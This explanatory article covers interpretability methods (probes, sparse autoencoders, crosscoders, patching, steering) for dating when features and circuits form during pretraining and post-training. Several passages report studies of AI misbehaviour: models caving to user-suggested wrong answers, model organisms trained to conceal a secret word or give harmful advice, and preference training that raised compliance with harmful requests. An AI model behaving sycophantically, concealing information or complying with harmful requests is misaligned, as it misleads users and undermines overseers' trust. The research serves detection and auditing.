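# Where interpretable internal structure forms in language models: pretraining and post-training

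## What counts as internal structure, and what happens at each stage of training?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. In the longest stage, it learns to predict trillions of tokens of web pages, code and academic papers. Shorter stages afterwards turn it into an assistant that answers questions and reasons through problems.

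Interpretability researchers look inside language models for parts that people can name, such as a pattern of numbers that tracks a concept or a small group of components that does one recognisable job. They have mostly examined finished models, which leaves open when these parts formed. A researcher who finds the components behind a chatbot's habit cannot tell from the chatbot alone whether they came from text prediction or from assistant training.

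### The stages of training

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, is one of the few developers that publish enough for outsiders to follow a model's training from start to finish. It released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for a whole family of models with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The table lists the training stages of Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

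| Stage | What the training optimises | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prediction of the next token | 5.5 trillion tokens |
| Midtraining | The same, on selected data | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs |
| Long-context extension | The same, with long documents mixed in | 100 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Imitation of example responses | About 2.25 million examples, 45 billion tokens |
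| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Preferred responses relative to rejected ones | 200,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Reward on the model's own responses | About 105,000 prompts |

In pretraining, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token at each position in a document. The optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The objective has no separate term for answering questions, being helpful or acting as an assistant.

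Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. Ettinger and colleagues used mathematics, code, question answering and instruction data, ran the stage twice with the data in different orders, and averaged the two sets of weights. The model's score on their group of mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.4 to 69.7, with less than 4% as many tokens as pretraining had used. They included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for later training. The Olmo 3 base model, meaning the model before post-training, has therefore already seen a good deal of text that resembles an assistant's work. A structure found in a base model like this one may not have come from plain web text.

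A base model's response to a question can look odd because the model may keep generating text after the answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then continued with executive orders, a gambling law and calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model of the same size, had the same fact but gave only the name and Bush's dates in office.

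SFT uses the same next-token loss, now on prompts paired with responses to imitate. For Olmo 3 Think, other reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of those responses, and this makes the stage a case of distillation. DPO works on pairs instead. For a prompt x, the version used for Olmo 3 gives each response y a score:

$$s(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\bigr)$$

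Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from the start of the stage, |y| is the response's length in tokens, and β sets how strongly the objective weighs departures from the frozen copy. Training maximises the average of log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. This objective depends only on the difference between the two scores, which grows when training raises the preferred response's likelihood, relative to the frozen copy, more than the rejected one's. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred responses from a large Qwen 3 model and the rejected ones from a tiny one. By this point, training Olmo to imitate more of the large model's responses made it worse, but pairing them with the tiny model's bad responses made it better.

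In the RL stage, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a checker scores each one by comparing a mathematical answer with the reference, running code against tests, or having another model judge it. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group of eight. Training makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. If all eight get the same score, the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. This kind of RL therefore reinforces behavior the model already produces at least some of the time.

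The later stages used to take little compute compared with pretraining. Lambert puts RL at about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, with 147,000 GPU hours against 2.8 million for pretraining, but he adds that the share is growing fast in frontier models. RL also grew on a smaller scale for Olmo. Its developers first ran RL for about five days, then continued for another 21, and the model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

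### Inside the network

Suppose a user asks a multiple-choice question whose right answer is C, and adds "I think the answer is B." Many models that would otherwise have answered C answer B. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call the added sentence a cue and the switch caving, and they trace caving through several families of open models.

The network turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the result of its computation to the vector. The vector at a given layer and token is called an activation. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 has 64 layers, and each activation has 5,120 numbers. The final vector at the last token of the prompt determines the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

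Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. Attention heads, of which this model has 40 per layer, carry information from one token's position to another's, and each head computes how much weight to give to every earlier token. MLPs work on one position at a time, and researchers often associate them with stored facts. In the multiple-choice example, an MLP might supply what the model has learned about the subject of the question, while heads carry the user's "B" to the position where the answer begins. Gupta and colleagues found heads in the middle and late layers, which they call readers, whose strongest attention from that last position usually falls on the letter in the cue. Other heads, which they call writers, strongly affect whether the model caves but usually attend most to something else.

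A feature is a pattern in activations, often a direction, that corresponds to a concept people can name. For example, activations would extend far along a direction for "the user has proposed an answer" when the prompt contains such a proposal, and hardly at all otherwise. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit more strictly, as a subgraph of the network that runs from input to output and suffices to produce the behaviour. The nodes of the graph are attention heads and MLPs, and the edges are causal dependencies between them.

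Researchers do not always meet that standard. Gupta and colleagues have good evidence that their heads matter, but they checked whether the readers act through the writers only in Gemma-2-2b, and three heads picked at random acted through the same writers. The evidence for which heads belong to their "circuit" is therefore stronger than the evidence for how those heads connect.

### The tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. To test whether a network represents the user's suggestion, researchers would collect activations from prompts with and without a suggestion and train the probe to tell the two sets apart. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the rest of the network may not use it.

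A probe needs someone to choose the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions d_i and rewrites each activation x as approximately b + Σ f_i d_i, where b is a constant vector and nearly all the strengths f_i are zero. Researchers then label each direction by the texts that make it active. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from an interpretability company, gives labels such as "encouraging and positive language". (A crosscoder extends the method to several models or checkpoints at once.)

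Researchers use the remaining tools to intervene on the network. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. Gupta and colleagues ran each question with and without the cue and replaced the output of chosen heads in the cued run with their output from the uncued run. Patching eight chosen heads restored 69% to 92% of the lost correct answers in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, while patching random sets of eight restored at most 8%. In Qwen-2.5-14B the effect was spread over more heads.

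Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component or direction, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average, to see whether the behaviour persists. The removal can push the network into a state it never otherwise enters, so the behaviour may fail for unrelated reasons.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Gupta and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and its base model at one early layer, then added it to the base model. On 120 test items, the steered model gave the cued wrong answer 87% of the time, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model. Adding a random direction did not raise the rate. Without the cue, the steered model answered only 40% of these questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model, so the direction changed more than the model's response to the cue.

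### Present, used, triggered

"The model has a circuit for this" can mean several things, and studies of when structure forms often run them together.

Saying that a model has an internal structure can mean that the structure is *present*, *used* or *triggered*. A structure is present if it exists in the weights and researchers can read it out of the activations under some conditions. It is used if removing or altering it changes the model's behaviour. It is triggered if it activates in the right situations. For example, a model might have a working mechanism for refusing dangerous requests and still comply when the request comes as part of a short story, because nothing in the story triggers the mechanism.

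Training can change how a model uses existing internal structure, or what triggers it, without creating new structure. Cue-following is a fairly clear example. Most of the base models that Gupta and colleagues tested already switch from a correct answer to follow a cue when they read the question as plain text. In chat format, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, most of them rarely answer correctly, so a cue has few correct answers to overturn. The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue. After this, it switched in chat format at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Patching the same eight attention heads undid 54% to 73% of the switches.

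Fine-tuning on 200 examples changes the weights, so it could have built something new. Stronger evidence comes from a test that involved no training. Placing eight generic dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate of cued wrong answers from 22% to 69%, on items where an aligned model gives in to the cue. The weights did not change, so the prompt can only have triggered what was already present. When the researchers wrote the same eight texts without chat roles, the cue had no more effect than it did with no added text.

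Post-training can also change how strongly a model uses its internal structure. In 12 of 13 comparisons across two open model families, the cue influenced the answer more at the final RL checkpoint than at the DPO checkpoint. But when the researchers replaced these heads' query and output weights in an aligned model with those from the base model, the model gave in about as often as before. The heads still received input from the layers below, which kept their post-trained weights. Post-training therefore probably changed the input to the heads and left the heads themselves mostly unchanged.

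### Two views of post-training

On one view, pretraining forms nearly all of the structure and post-training selects from it. The best-known statement of this view is the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis from the paper *LIMA*, which Lambert quotes. It holds that knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use. Lambert's own version, the elicitation theory, compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis from which a good team extracts more speed over a season. A new round of post-training raised one small Ai2 model's benchmark average from 35 to 48 with most of its pretraining unchanged. Work on internals gives the view some support. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) concludes that post-training amplifies an existing mechanism for sycophantic agreement rather than installing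 one from scratch. The ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 in the tuned model.

The opposing view is that post-training builds new mechanisms, or reorganises old ones so thoroughly that the base model is a poor guide to the final model. Lambert partly agrees. He thinks the superficial hypothesis is wrong, citing base models that learn long chains of reasoning under RL, and expects elicitation to remain the right description only for lighter post-training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) tracked task circuits in Mistral-7B through further training and found that the attention parts moved a lot while the MLP parts mostly stayed in place. The training method may also matter. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that RL preserved more of the original circuit than SFT did in one 3-billion-parameter model tuned on science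 questions.

Part of this disagreement is about words, since one side calls it reuse when a head's effect doubles and the other calls it change. Benchmark gains don't settle the disagreement either. Olmo's 20-point gain on IFBench could come from a new mechanism or from an old one that now activates reliably. Circuits that appear after post-training and that no prompt can elicit from the base model would be harder to reconcile with the selection view.

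Any plan to shape a model through its internals depends on how much its structure changes after pretraining. If the structure is mostly in place by then, developers can label it once and then watch or steer what post-training does with it, which is roughly what Goodfire hopes to do. If circuits migrate, the labels become outdated during the training they were meant to guide.

The answer also affects where to look for a remedy. The 200 examples that set off caving contained no cues, so a developer searching them for flattery would have found nothing to delete. By contrast, Ai2 (2026) reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire's researchers traced part of the change to individual pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it, so the developers could go back and change the data.

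## How can researchers tell when a feature or circuit formed?

The most direct way to date a feature is to look for it in checkpoints from different points in training. A researcher trains the same kind of probe on each checkpoint and notes when the probe begins to succeed. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) used this method on Pythia, a family of open models with public pretraining checkpoints, testing six model sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

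The probes had to read the right answer to simple, tightly controlled tasks from the models' activations. By step 1,000, they scored at least 0.99 at every model size, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The models' own outputs took far longer to reflect the right answer. On the same scale, the 12-billion-parameter model's answers rose from 0.524 to 0.909 over training and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

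Xun did not probe the models at step 0, so we can't conclude that the feature formed in the first 1,000 steps. An untrained network might have passed too.

### What a successful probe shows

Untrained networks do surprisingly well on probing tests. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, probed LSTMs, an older type of language network, for parts of speech and for a finer set of grammatical tags. With all the labelled data, probes on a randomly initialised network came within 3 percentage points of those on the best trained network for parts of speech, and within 8 for the finer tags. With 1% of that data, probes on the trained network lost only 2 and 9 points respectively, while those on the untrained network fell below a baseline that gives each word its most common tag.

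Their explanation is that a random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. The activation at one word still holds traces of the neighbouring words, and a probe with enough training examples can memorise which word combinations go with which tag. Probes identified neighbouring words more accurately from the untrained network's activations than from those of any trained network.

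Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorisation by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and training probes to predict the labels. Since the labels have no pattern, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the network.

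Accuracy can also rank two sets of activations in the wrong order. In the language model that Hewitt and Liang studied, the first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had a larger gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on random labels (31.4 points against 26.0). Similarly, probe accuracy might rise between two checkpoints because words became easier to identify, even if the activations encoded no more about grammar.

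Control tasks have a weakness too, because their scores depend partly on the network and not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when the probe is applied to a random network. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which takes into account how difficult the labels are to extract. This measure separates trained from random networks much more clearly than accuracy does. For dating a feature, though, the simplest safeguard is to run the same probe at step 0.

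Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need the same safeguard, because a high interpretability score does not show that training produced a feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from example texts, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature fired. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models. The random copies' features were simpler, though, and mostly fired on one or a few particular tokens. Unlike the trained models' features, they did not become more abstract in later layers.

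A model may not use a feature even if training produced it. One test is to ablate the direction that the probe found, an approach that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits to Elazar and colleagues. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small models learned to match brackets, and probes could read nesting depth, the distance to the matching bracket, and which opening bracket had to be closed next. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to that opening bracket severely reduced it.

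Larger models also have readable features that have little influence on their predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether directions in a model's activations represent a word's category. In two Llama models, the directions both revealed the category and controlled the model's predictions fairly well. In Qwen3 14B, they often revealed the category but controlled predictions only weakly.

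Xun tested whether the models used the probe's direction at each checkpoint by steering with it and comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effects did not clearly differ. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering with the probe's direction made the answers worse.

This is weaker evidence of disuse than it looks, because in the two largest models the measurement noise was greater than the largest effect in the whole study. The larger models also learned to give the right answers, so something in them must have carried the information to the output. Later layers may simply read a different direction from the one that works best for a probe.

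Dating a feature or circuit also depends on correctly labelled checkpoints. Xun found a widely copied release of Pythia-2.8B in which differently labelled checkpoints held identical weights. Anyone who compared those checkpoints would have seen no change in the model's features.

### Trying one model's parts in the other

Many developers release only a base model and a finished one. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so a researcher can usually take a probe, steering vector or activation from one model and try it directly in the other.

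Suppose someone trains a probe on a base model to detect that a user has said something false. If the probe still works in the chat model, the direction existed before post-training and survived it. If it fails, post-training may have removed the feature or moved it to another direction. Researchers can also train a probe on the chat model and test it in the base model. If it works there, the information was present before post-training. If it fails, post-training may have built the feature, or the base model may represent the concept along another direction.

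If the base model's probe works in the chat model but the chat model's probe fails in the base model, post-training probably kept the old signal and added a new one that the chat model's probe relies on. If only the chat model's probe works in the other model, that suggests something was lost in post-training. The base model's probe may have used several signals that occurred together, and post-training kept only some of them.

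A difference in activation scale can make a base model and its chat version look more different than they are. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found larger activations in the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 2B than in its base version. A steering vector of fixed length is therefore smaller relative to the chat model's activations, and could fail there for that reason alone.

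Probes and steering vectors also test different halves of a mechanism. A probe shows whether the earlier layers produce a signal, while a steering vector supplies the signal artificially and so shows only whether the later layers respond to it.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied a Llama chat model that further training had taught a false fact about baking, and found a direction associated with that fact. When they added this direction to the model as it was before that training, it agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally denied, correctly.

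The earlier model could respond to the signal, but there is no evidence that it produced the signal by itself or already held the false belief. The researchers ran the same test on models that had learned to give harmful advice well beyond the narrow topic of their training data. Steering with the direction again worked in the earlier model, and they conclude that the capability was present but normally inactive. They may be right, but the baking result shows that steering alone can't establish this.

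Swapping components between models avoids part of this problem, because the swapped-in part has to work with the inputs it gets from the surrounding network. In their cue-following study, Gupta and colleagues put the base model's attention-head weights into an aligned model and saw little change. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which whole SAE dictionaries from a base model also largely carried over to its fine-tuned versions. That suggests fine-tuning keeps most features, but a dictionary from the base model has no entries for concepts that only the tuned model has. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, address this by training the base model's dictionary further and tracking how its features change.

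### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues, a team at Anthropic, built the crosscoder to find shared and exclusive features in a single training run. Both models read the same text x, which gives the activations h^base(x) and h^chat(x) at a chosen layer. For each feature j, the crosscoder computes one strength from the two together:

$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\bigr)$$

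ReLU turns negative values into zero, and the vectors e_j and the constant b_j are learned. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the shared strengths, using a separate set of decoder vectors d_j for each model m:

$$\hat h^{m}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{m} + b^{m}, \qquad m \in \{\text{base}, \text{chat}\}$$

Training minimises the average over many texts of:

$$L(x) = \sum_m \lVert h^m(x) - \hat h^m(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\bigl(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\bigr)$$

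The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, keeps the number of active features small, and λ sets its weight. Because the strengths are shared, the crosscoder matches features by the texts on which they fire, even if they point in different directions in the two models. (*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies the same idea to checkpoints from pretraining.)

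The length, or norm, of a decoder vector shows how much the feature contributes to that model. Whenever the feature fires, the training loss includes a penalty that grows with the length of the base vector. Only a more accurate base reconstruction can offset this penalty. If the base activations contain nothing like the feature, the loss is lowest when the base vector is zero. A norm near zero is therefore a sign that the base model lacks the feature.

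The penalty adds the two norms because this pushes weak contributions all the way to zero. With a chat norm of 1.0, giving the feature a base norm of 0.1 raises the sum from 1.0 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the norm of the two vectors joined into one, it would rise only to √(1.0² + 0.1²), about 1.005. The increase is therefore about twenty times as large when the norms are added.

To compare the norms, Minder and colleagues use this score:

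$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\bigr)}\right)$$

A feature with a base norm of 0.1 and a chat norm of 1.0 scores ½(1 + 0.9/1.0) = 0.95, and one with two norms of 1.0 scores ½(1 + 0) = 0.5. Features that score from 0.9 to 1.0 are called chat-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 shared, and those from 0 to 0.1 base-only. Other researchers divide one norm by the sum of both, which gives 0.91 for the chat norm in the first example, so cut-offs don't carry over from one paper to another.

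Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most shared features pointed in almost the same direction in both models. A few thousand had directions that were largely unrelated or even opposed, and the researchers suspect that the tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features.

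### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues showed that many chat-only features are mistakes, and that the L1 penalty causes them in two ways.

They call the first *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature fires at strength 1, and the base activation contains the concept at strength a. A base vector of length b leaves an error of (a − b)² and adds a penalty of λb. The sum is lowest at b = a − λ/2, or at b = 0 if that value is negative. With λ = 0.3, a concept of strength 1.0 in the chat model gets a vector of length 0.85, while the same concept at strength 0.1 in the base model gets a vector of length zero. The score is then 1, although the concept exists in both models.

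The second is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. A shared feature with two norms of 1.0 adds a penalty of 2λ when it fires at strength 1. Two exclusive features with norms of 1.0 add the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the loss is the same whether or not the concept is split. The researchers found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly identical directions. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly on different texts, which suggests that both models represent those concepts in the same way but different situations trigger them.

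The proposed remedy is a crosscoder that uses a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK. For a batch of n texts, it keeps the n × k strongest feature activations, weighted by their decoder norms, and sets the rest to zero. Nothing penalises the norms directly, so small decoder vectors for the base model can survive. A concept split into two features now takes up two of the n × k places, while a single shared feature would take up one.

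To check the labels, they measured how well each tuned-only feature accounts for the base model's activations. For each model, they fitted the multiple β of the feature's chat vector that best matches the activations when the feature fires, then divided the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the table, a label counts as false if the ratio is above 0.6.

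| Models compared | Tuned-only features, L1 crosscoder | Tuned-only features, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (2,132 false) | 134 (1 false) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (1,071 false) | 17 (2 false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (1,210 false) | 97 (13 false) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 (235 false) | 0 |
| A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, before and after more RL | 59 (58 false) | 0 |

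A researcher using the ordinary crosscoder would have concluded that chat training added thousands of new concepts to Gemma, but about two thirds of them were already in the base model.

The features that survived in the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder recognisably relate to being an assistant. One fires on requests for harmful instructions and another on remarks that stereotype a group. Others fire when the user states something false, asks about the model's feelings, or requests a reply of a certain length. About 40% fire mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. The features also affect behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the one for harmful requests and asked how to make cheese, the model at first declined on safety grounds, then gave some general information.

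A patching test supports the ranking by norm. The researchers took activations from the base model, added the contributions of chosen features, and fed the result into the later layers of the chat model. For the first few tokens of a response, adding the higher-scoring half of the top-ranked features closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while adding the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the ordinary crosscoder, higher-scoring features did no better than lower-scoring ones.

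Even the remaining chat-only features may not be new. Since a crosscoder matches features by when they fire, an old refusal feature that starts to fire on different prompts can look like a chat-only one. Minder and colleagues say their method cannot tell the two apart. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues saw a similar error in artificial data, where the crosscoder labelled shared features as exclusive to one model when the two models activated them on different inputs.

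### Crosscoders that reserve room for differences

BatchTopK reduces false alarms, but it can miss real differences. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers it by 1.2 in total, so it takes priority over an exclusive feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that this competition also distorts the exclusive features that remain in an L1 crosscoder. These features remain only if they explain a lot, so they fire about ten times as often as shared features and mix unrelated concepts. The researchers designated a small group of features as always shared and gave them a much lower penalty. Because this group captured what the models have in common, the exclusive features became easier to interpret.

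Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further with the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary in advance into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B and shared features. For each exclusive feature, they fix the other model's decoder vector at zero. In artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders but usually produced more false positives. They accept this because missing a feature in a safety audit is worse than checking an extra one.

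With this design, a decoder norm of zero is not evidence that the other model lacks the concept, because Jiralerspong and Bricken set the norm to zero themselves. They therefore tested separately whether features transfer between models. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to convert each feature's vector, and steered each model with its version of the vector. A language model then rated how similar the results were. Features from the dedicated sections failed to transfer more often than the most exclusive features of a standard crosscoder. But the study compared unrelated models, such as Llama and Qwen, and did not test whether the design can distinguish features formed in post-training from older ones.

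Delta-Crosscoder is meant for small changes from narrow fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, though with a smaller limit on how many can be active at once. They also add a term to the loss:

$$L_\Delta = \bigl\lVert (h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here z_Δ holds the strengths of the reserved features, and the columns of each matrix W are their decoder vectors for that model. The term trains the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two activations, however small, using only the reserved features. To make the differences easier to see, the researchers also had each model write responses to the same prompts and ran both models on all of the resulting texts.

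Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a known quirk. Some had learned false facts, one had learned to conceal a secret word, one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and others gave harmful advice. A method succeeded on a model if researchers could link at least one of the method's features to the quirk by steering with the feature and examining the texts that activated it most strongly. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, the design with designated shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four (the paper's own list names five for one of its two BatchTopK settings). The comparison did not include Dedicated Feature Crosscoders.

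A method designed to find differences between models might report some that don't exist, so Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a Llama model. Every reserved feature had nearly equal norms in the two copies, with a share between 0.492 and 0.506. The method therefore didn't produce false differences between identical models, but it could still label an old feature as new when the models do differ. Their steering results show that the directions it finds often work in the earlier model too.

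### Why a missing feature proves little

Each of these dictionaries starts training from random weights, so a different random seed can produce a different set of features. Lindsey and colleagues cite this randomness as one reason features are hard to match between separately trained SAEs. A crosscoder avoids the matching problem within a single run, but a second run may still divide the concepts differently. A claim that a feature first appeared after post-training is stronger if it holds across dictionaries trained with several seeds.

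Dictionaries are also incomplete. In Minder and colleagues' patching test on full responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap to the chat model than the part it did rebuild. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that even their largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything a model represents. Most of these studies also examine a single middle layer and only the texts the researchers chose, so they would miss a feature that operates in another layer or that none of those texts trigger.

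BatchTopK crosscoders missed the change made by fine-tuning in at least half of the ten model organisms, even though the researchers knew that every model had changed and what to look for. Researchers searching a base model for an unknown feature have neither advantage, so the feature may exist even if they don't find it.

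## Which features and circuits appear during pretraining, and in what order?

When researchers train a crosscoder on many checkpoints from one pretraining run, the decoder norms show when each feature appears, grows and fades. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 32 of the 154 public checkpoints: all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of the run. They focused on one middle layer of each model.

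A step is one update of the weights. Pythia saw about 2 million tokens per step and 286 billion over the whole run, which gives these dates:

| What happens | Step | Tokens seen | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from random initialisation weaken and recover | about 128 | 0.3 billion | 0.1% |
| Most new features begin to form | about 1,000 | 2 billion | 0.7% |
| Previous-token features appear | 1,000 to 5,000 | 2 to 10 billion | 0.7% to 3.5% |
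| Most induction and context-sensitive features appear | 10,000 to 100,000 | 20 to 200 billion | 7% to 70% |

A previous-token feature fires on the token right after a particular token. An induction feature fires when a token from earlier in the text appears again, and helps predict the same continuation as before. Context-sensitive features stay active through long stretches of one kind of text. All three types were identified in the larger model using simple rules.

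Simple features tend to appear before complex ones, but the relationship is weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen new features of the smaller model, from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings correlated with when each feature peaked (r = 0.309), so complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing.

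### The first thousand steps

The training loss falls fastest before most of these features exist. Ge and colleagues think the model is learning how common each token is and which token tends to follow which during this period. They found that the model's predictions quickly came close to the real frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens. The loss also came close to the lowest value a model could reach from those frequencies alone before new features formed.

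Some features exist at step 0, when the weights are still random. They mostly track individual tokens, and they recover around step 128 and then slowly decline. Most features in the first two layers of the 160-million-parameter model are of this kind. A feature that is present at every checkpoint may therefore not be a result of training.

Around step 1,000, a typical feature also changes direction, ending up nearly at right angles to where it pointed before. It turns more slowly after that, and its direction at the end of training still partly matches its direction just after the turn. A steering vector from step 500 would therefore probably do nothing useful in the final model, though one from step 5,000 might partly work.

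Most features last once they form. The typical new feature was present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, close to the maximum of 66%, because only 21 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually.

These findings depend on decoder norms being a fair measure of a feature's presence. To check this, the researchers trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature fires. The probes made fewer errors where the norm was larger, with an average correlation of −0.87 between norm and error.

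Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used a simpler method and found that concepts appeared later in training. They trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B, using its activations on exam questions, and then applied it to 24 earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share of active concepts rose most between steps 30,000 and 40,000, by 56 percentage points. Concepts from physics, mathematics and law appeared before those from history, biology and chemistry.

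But this SAE learned its directions from the finished model, so it would probably miss a concept that an early checkpoint represented along a different direction. The rotation that Ge and colleagues found suggests this would happen often. The share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and the model is unlikely to have briefly lost so many. The dates probably show when activations came to resemble the finished model's, which could be long after the concepts formed.

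### How an induction circuit forms

Induction features are related to the induction circuit, the best-known example of a circuit that forms during training. Suppose a text has mentioned "Captain Okafor" once and has now reached the word "Captain" again. Treating each word as one token, the circuit works like this:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from the first "Okafor" to the token before it. It adds to the activation at "Okafor" the information that the previous token was "Captain".
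2. At the second "Captain", an induction head in a later layer searches for positions whose previous token was "Captain", and finds the first "Okafor".
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token it found, which makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word.

The search works through the usual attention calculation. A head computes a query vector q at the current position and a key vector k_i at each position i up to and including it. Leaving out a scaling factor, its attention to position i is:

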